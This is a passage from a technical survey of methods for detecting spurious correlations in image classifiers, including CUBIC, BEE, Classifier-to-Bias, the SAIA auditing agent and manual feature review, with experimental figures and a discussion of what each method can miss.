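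The search needs no misclassified images, and the score tracks bias well when the concept is fixed. Méndez and colleagues trained 12 Waterbirds classifiers, varying how strongly bird type correlated with background. They ranked the classifiers by the score for water and by how much water's effect on accuracy differed between the two kinds of bird. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.99.

Finding the right concept among 160,000 is harder. The researchers trained classifiers on more than 4,000 versions of CelebA, each with a different combination of class, correlated attribute and strength of correlation. The table shows how often the attribute with the largest measured effect was among the top suggestions. *Bias-to-Text* (B2T), an older method, extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images.

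| Dataset and method | First suggestion | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, CUBIC | 21% | 32% | 37% |
| CelebA, B2T | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Waterbirds, CUBIC | 29% | 58% | 71% |
| Waterbirds, B2T | 33% | 54% | 63% |

The Waterbirds percentages correspond to 24 tests. CUBIC's first suggestion was right in 7 and B2T's in 8, which is no real difference. The CelebA comparison is much larger and clearly favours CUBIC, but an auditor who read only CUBIC's top five suggestions would still miss the strongest labelled bias in almost two out of three cases. When Méndez and colleagues gave CUBIC a short list of possible attributes, its top five included the right one 73% of the time, so much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what to look for.

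A score of zero also doesn't mean a concept has no effect. In one Waterbirds classifier, water had a measurable effect on accuracy but scored −0.002. In another, trained on balanced data, it had almost no effect but scored 0.045. The score is better suited to comparing how strongly two classifiers respond to the same concept than to declaring one of them unbiased.

#### Reading the weights of a trained probe

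Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, call their method BEE. It also uses a linear classifier on CLIP's representation, but it takes its phrases from automatic captions of the training images. Each class's weights start at the vector for the class name, so before training the weights for "fire truck" point towards the words "fire truck". Training moves them towards whatever else helps to predict the label. The method then removes phrases related to any class and ranks the rest by

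(similarity to this class's weights) − (lowest similarity to any class's weights)

If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.35 to the weights for "fire truck" and its lowest similarity to any class's weights is −0.10, its score is the difference, 0.45. An automatic rule then finds the point where the sorted scores stop falling steeply and keeps the phrases above it.

Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the results with generated pictures, which they checked by hand. They made 1,000 pictures for each description and ran the ImageNet classifier on them:

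| Picture | Correct class | Class suggested by the added cue |
|---|---|---|
| A peafowl | 100% | 0% |
| A peafowl with firemen | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| A Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | – |
| A Bernese mountain dog near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| A Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | 0% |
| The same breed in the lap of a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

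The peafowl result is strong evidence of reliance, because a busier picture alone would not shift nearly all the predictions to "fire truck". The other two results are less clear, because the classifier assigned most of the pictures it no longer recognised to classes other than the expected one, perhaps because the dog was smaller or the food filled more of the picture. Pictures with an unrelated object of the same size would have helped to separate these effects.

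The firemen also caused errors in networks that were not built on CLIP. Accuracy on the peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1% for a ResNet-50 and to 81.5% for a Swin transformer. This suggests that the association comes from ImageNet, where firefighters often appear beside fire trucks. But the effect varies so much between networks that an auditor must test the one in use.

BEE can work when the training set contains no exceptions to the bias. The researchers removed every waterbird over land and every landbird over water, then trained a new classifier with a penalty for treating the concepts BEE had found as evidence for one class over another. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they penalised random phrases. On CelebA it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%, so penalising plausible names for the bias did little to remove it.

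### Finding or making new test images

The methods so far depend on a collection of images or on a classifier built on CLIP. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) aimed to audit any classifier using only a description of its task. A language model proposes attributes that might affect each class. For "minibus", one attribute is lighting, with values such as "daytime" and "night-time". The model then writes a caption for each value, and a search engine finds 20 images per caption. The bias score for a value is the classifier's accuracy on its images minus its average accuracy on the images for the attribute's other values.

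If the classifier recognises 18 of 20 daytime minibuses and 12 of 20 at night, daytime scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The method reports a bias when the score is at least 0.05 in either direction. With 20 images, a single photograph changes accuracy by 0.05, so chance alone will produce many reports of bias.

The results reflect this problem. On CelebA, with images from a web search, the method found 12.3% of the known biases with the correct direction and 6.9% with the wrong direction, and missed 80.8%. On ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet with labels for factors such as pose and lighting, it found 7.5% to 11.2% with the correct direction and 7.2% to 12.0% with the wrong direction. When the method identified an attribute that mattered on ImageNet-X, it was right about whether the attribute helped or hurt only about half the time.

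Some of the errors come from the search. Guimard and colleagues used CLIP to look for CelebA faces with combinations of attributes. Even when the target was just 1% of the matching images, CLIP found only a little over 40% of that number. Using more images per caption would reduce errors due to chance, but not errors from retrieving the wrong images.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI agent, SAIA, to design the tests. SAIA can run the model on any image, look at the highest-scoring images, generate new pictures and edit existing ones. If a model gives high scores to teddy bears in classrooms, SAIA may guess that the model relies on educational settings. It then generates images of teddy bears with and without such a setting. If the scores don't differ as expected, it revises the guess, for instance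 to children playing with the bear, and tests again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

To test the SAIA agent, the researchers built 130 models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach. Another language model compared SAIA's description and a rival method's with the correct answer. When the dependence was strong, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were equally good. SAIA also found that CLIP scores teachers higher when they are in classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, scores pedestrians higher when they are on crosswalks.

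The agent can stop too early. It found both attributes in four of the five models that needed two together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one of the five models where either attribute was enough, probably because the first explanation already predicted the scores well. An audit of a melanoma classifier that responds to either rulers or ink could therefore miss one of them.

SAIA did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that favours men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors about the world narrow the agent's guesses. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Classifier-to-Bias* used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, both far behind current models. Newer models should propose better tests, but the image generator must also draw the cue realistically, which is difficult for a rare artifact in a medical scan.

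### People looking at what the network has learned

Two ImageNet projects, Salient ImageNet and Spurious ImageNet, give people a larger part in the search. Both take learned features that matter for a class and show people the images that activate each feature most, with heatmaps. If the heatmaps for hummingbird photographs highlight the bird's throat, the feature is probably legitimate, but if they highlight a bird feeder, the network may be using the feeder as a shortcut.

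Nobody has to think of feeders in advance, and people can recognise a feature without having a phrase for it. The candidates also come from a trained network, not just from a dataset. But the approach can miss a cue that has no feature of its own, or whose feature ranks too low for anyone to look at. SpRAy also relies on people to interpret groups made by a computer, but it groups heatmaps of whole predictions.

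Choi and Lim object that such manual checks don't scale. Checking five features for each of 1,000 classes would take 5,000 judgements, or about 42 hours at 30 seconds each, which is substantial but feasible. Their own method also requires manual review. It found an average of 2.45 biases per class across several datasets, which would mean about 2,450 suggestions to check for 1,000 classes.

### What each method can miss

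| Method | Source of its candidates | Cues it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Trail | Patches of the audit images | Cues that cause too few mistakes, or that are spread over the whole image |
| ConceptScope | Features of CLIP's representation | Cues that CLIP doesn't encode, or that have no clear feature |
| CUBIC | 160,000 phrases from captions | Cues without a phrase, or whose phrase and appearance CLIP doesn't connect |
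| BEE | Automatic captions of the training images | Cues that the captions leave out, or that the filter removes |
| *Classifier-to-Bias* | Guesses by a language model | Cues that the model doesn't propose or the search engine can't find |
| SAIA | High-scoring images and an agent's guesses | A second cue, or one that the image generator can't draw |
| People viewing learned features | Features that matter for a class | Cues without a feature of their own, or with a low-ranking one |

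Factorizing activations can only find concepts that appear in the audit images. If those images come from a hospital that never uses rulers, it can't produce a ruler concept, even if the classifier was trained on thousands of images with rulers. Text-based methods and generated images can find cues missing from the audit images, but only cues that a person or program can describe.

The backbone is another limit. ConceptScope, CUBIC and the image version of BEE depend on CLIP, which may represent beaches and firefighters much better than gel bubbles. Choi and Lim recommend retraining the sparse autoencoder on medical images and using a more suitable backbone. Méndez and colleagues likewise say that their phrase list would need specialist terms. CLIP may also encode a cue that the auditor's own network ignores, so a method could flag a bias that the network doesn't have.

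A limited vocabulary can hide subtler biases. A slight difference in brightness between two scanners may have no everyday name, and a captioning program is unlikely to mention it. BEE's filter can also remove a real shortcut because it discards phrases related to any of the classes. "Ruler" and "Band Aid" are both ImageNet classes, so BEE could not identify either object as a shortcut for another class in an ImageNet audit.

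### Why a person must judge the result

All these methods look for associations, and many associations are legitimate. The automatic filters mostly check whether a concept is related to the class name. For the class "wearing glasses", CUBIC uses a language model to separate phrases about glasses from other phrases, which is easy because glasses are visible objects. Filtering is harder when the class is a diagnosis, since a general language model might treat "blue-white veil" as unrelated to melanoma. ConceptScope could make the same mistake if CLIP doesn't associate the veil with the word "melanoma", and would then list a medical sign as a bias.

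Filters can also miss a bias. A filter might accept "fire station" as legitimate because it is closely related to "fire truck", but a classifier that calls any vehicle outside a fire station a fire truck is using a shortcut.

Whether a signal is spurious can also depend on the model's purpose. Water behind a bird is a poor reason to call it a waterbird if the task is to recognise the bird itself, but the habitat may be useful to an ecologist who wants the most likely species given all the available evidence. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires expertise in the subject. Li and colleagues say that SAIA identifies what a model relies on but does not determine whether this is harmful.

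### Comparison with looking through the images

A person looking through the images may notice a stamp, an odd crop or a thumb at the edge of the frame, because they aren't limited to a phrase list or a backbone. At five seconds per image, an auditor could view 200 malignant and 200 benign lesions in about half an hour. If rulers were as common as in the SwordBench training images, the auditor would expect to see them in about 162 of the malignant images and 62 of the benign ones, and would almost certainly notice the difference.

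Rare cues are harder to find by browsing. If a stamp appears on 1% of malignant images and no benign ones, there is a 13% chance that the auditor's 200 malignant images include no stamps. Even two stamps would be too few to suggest a correlation. In a collection of 100,000 malignant images, however, the stamp would appear on about 1,000, and an automatic search could find a pattern that no one would notice by browsing. People can also easily miss subtle differences, such as a small change in brightness or contrast.

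None of the experiments above compared an automatic search with people browsing the same images, so it isn't known which would find more of the biases that matter. The two approaches work well together. An auditor who notices a single stamp can use it as the first example for a probe and rank the other images by similarity to it. When an automatic method returns "firemen", a person can look at the photographs and see whether the model might be responding to the people, their helmets or the red vehicle behind them.
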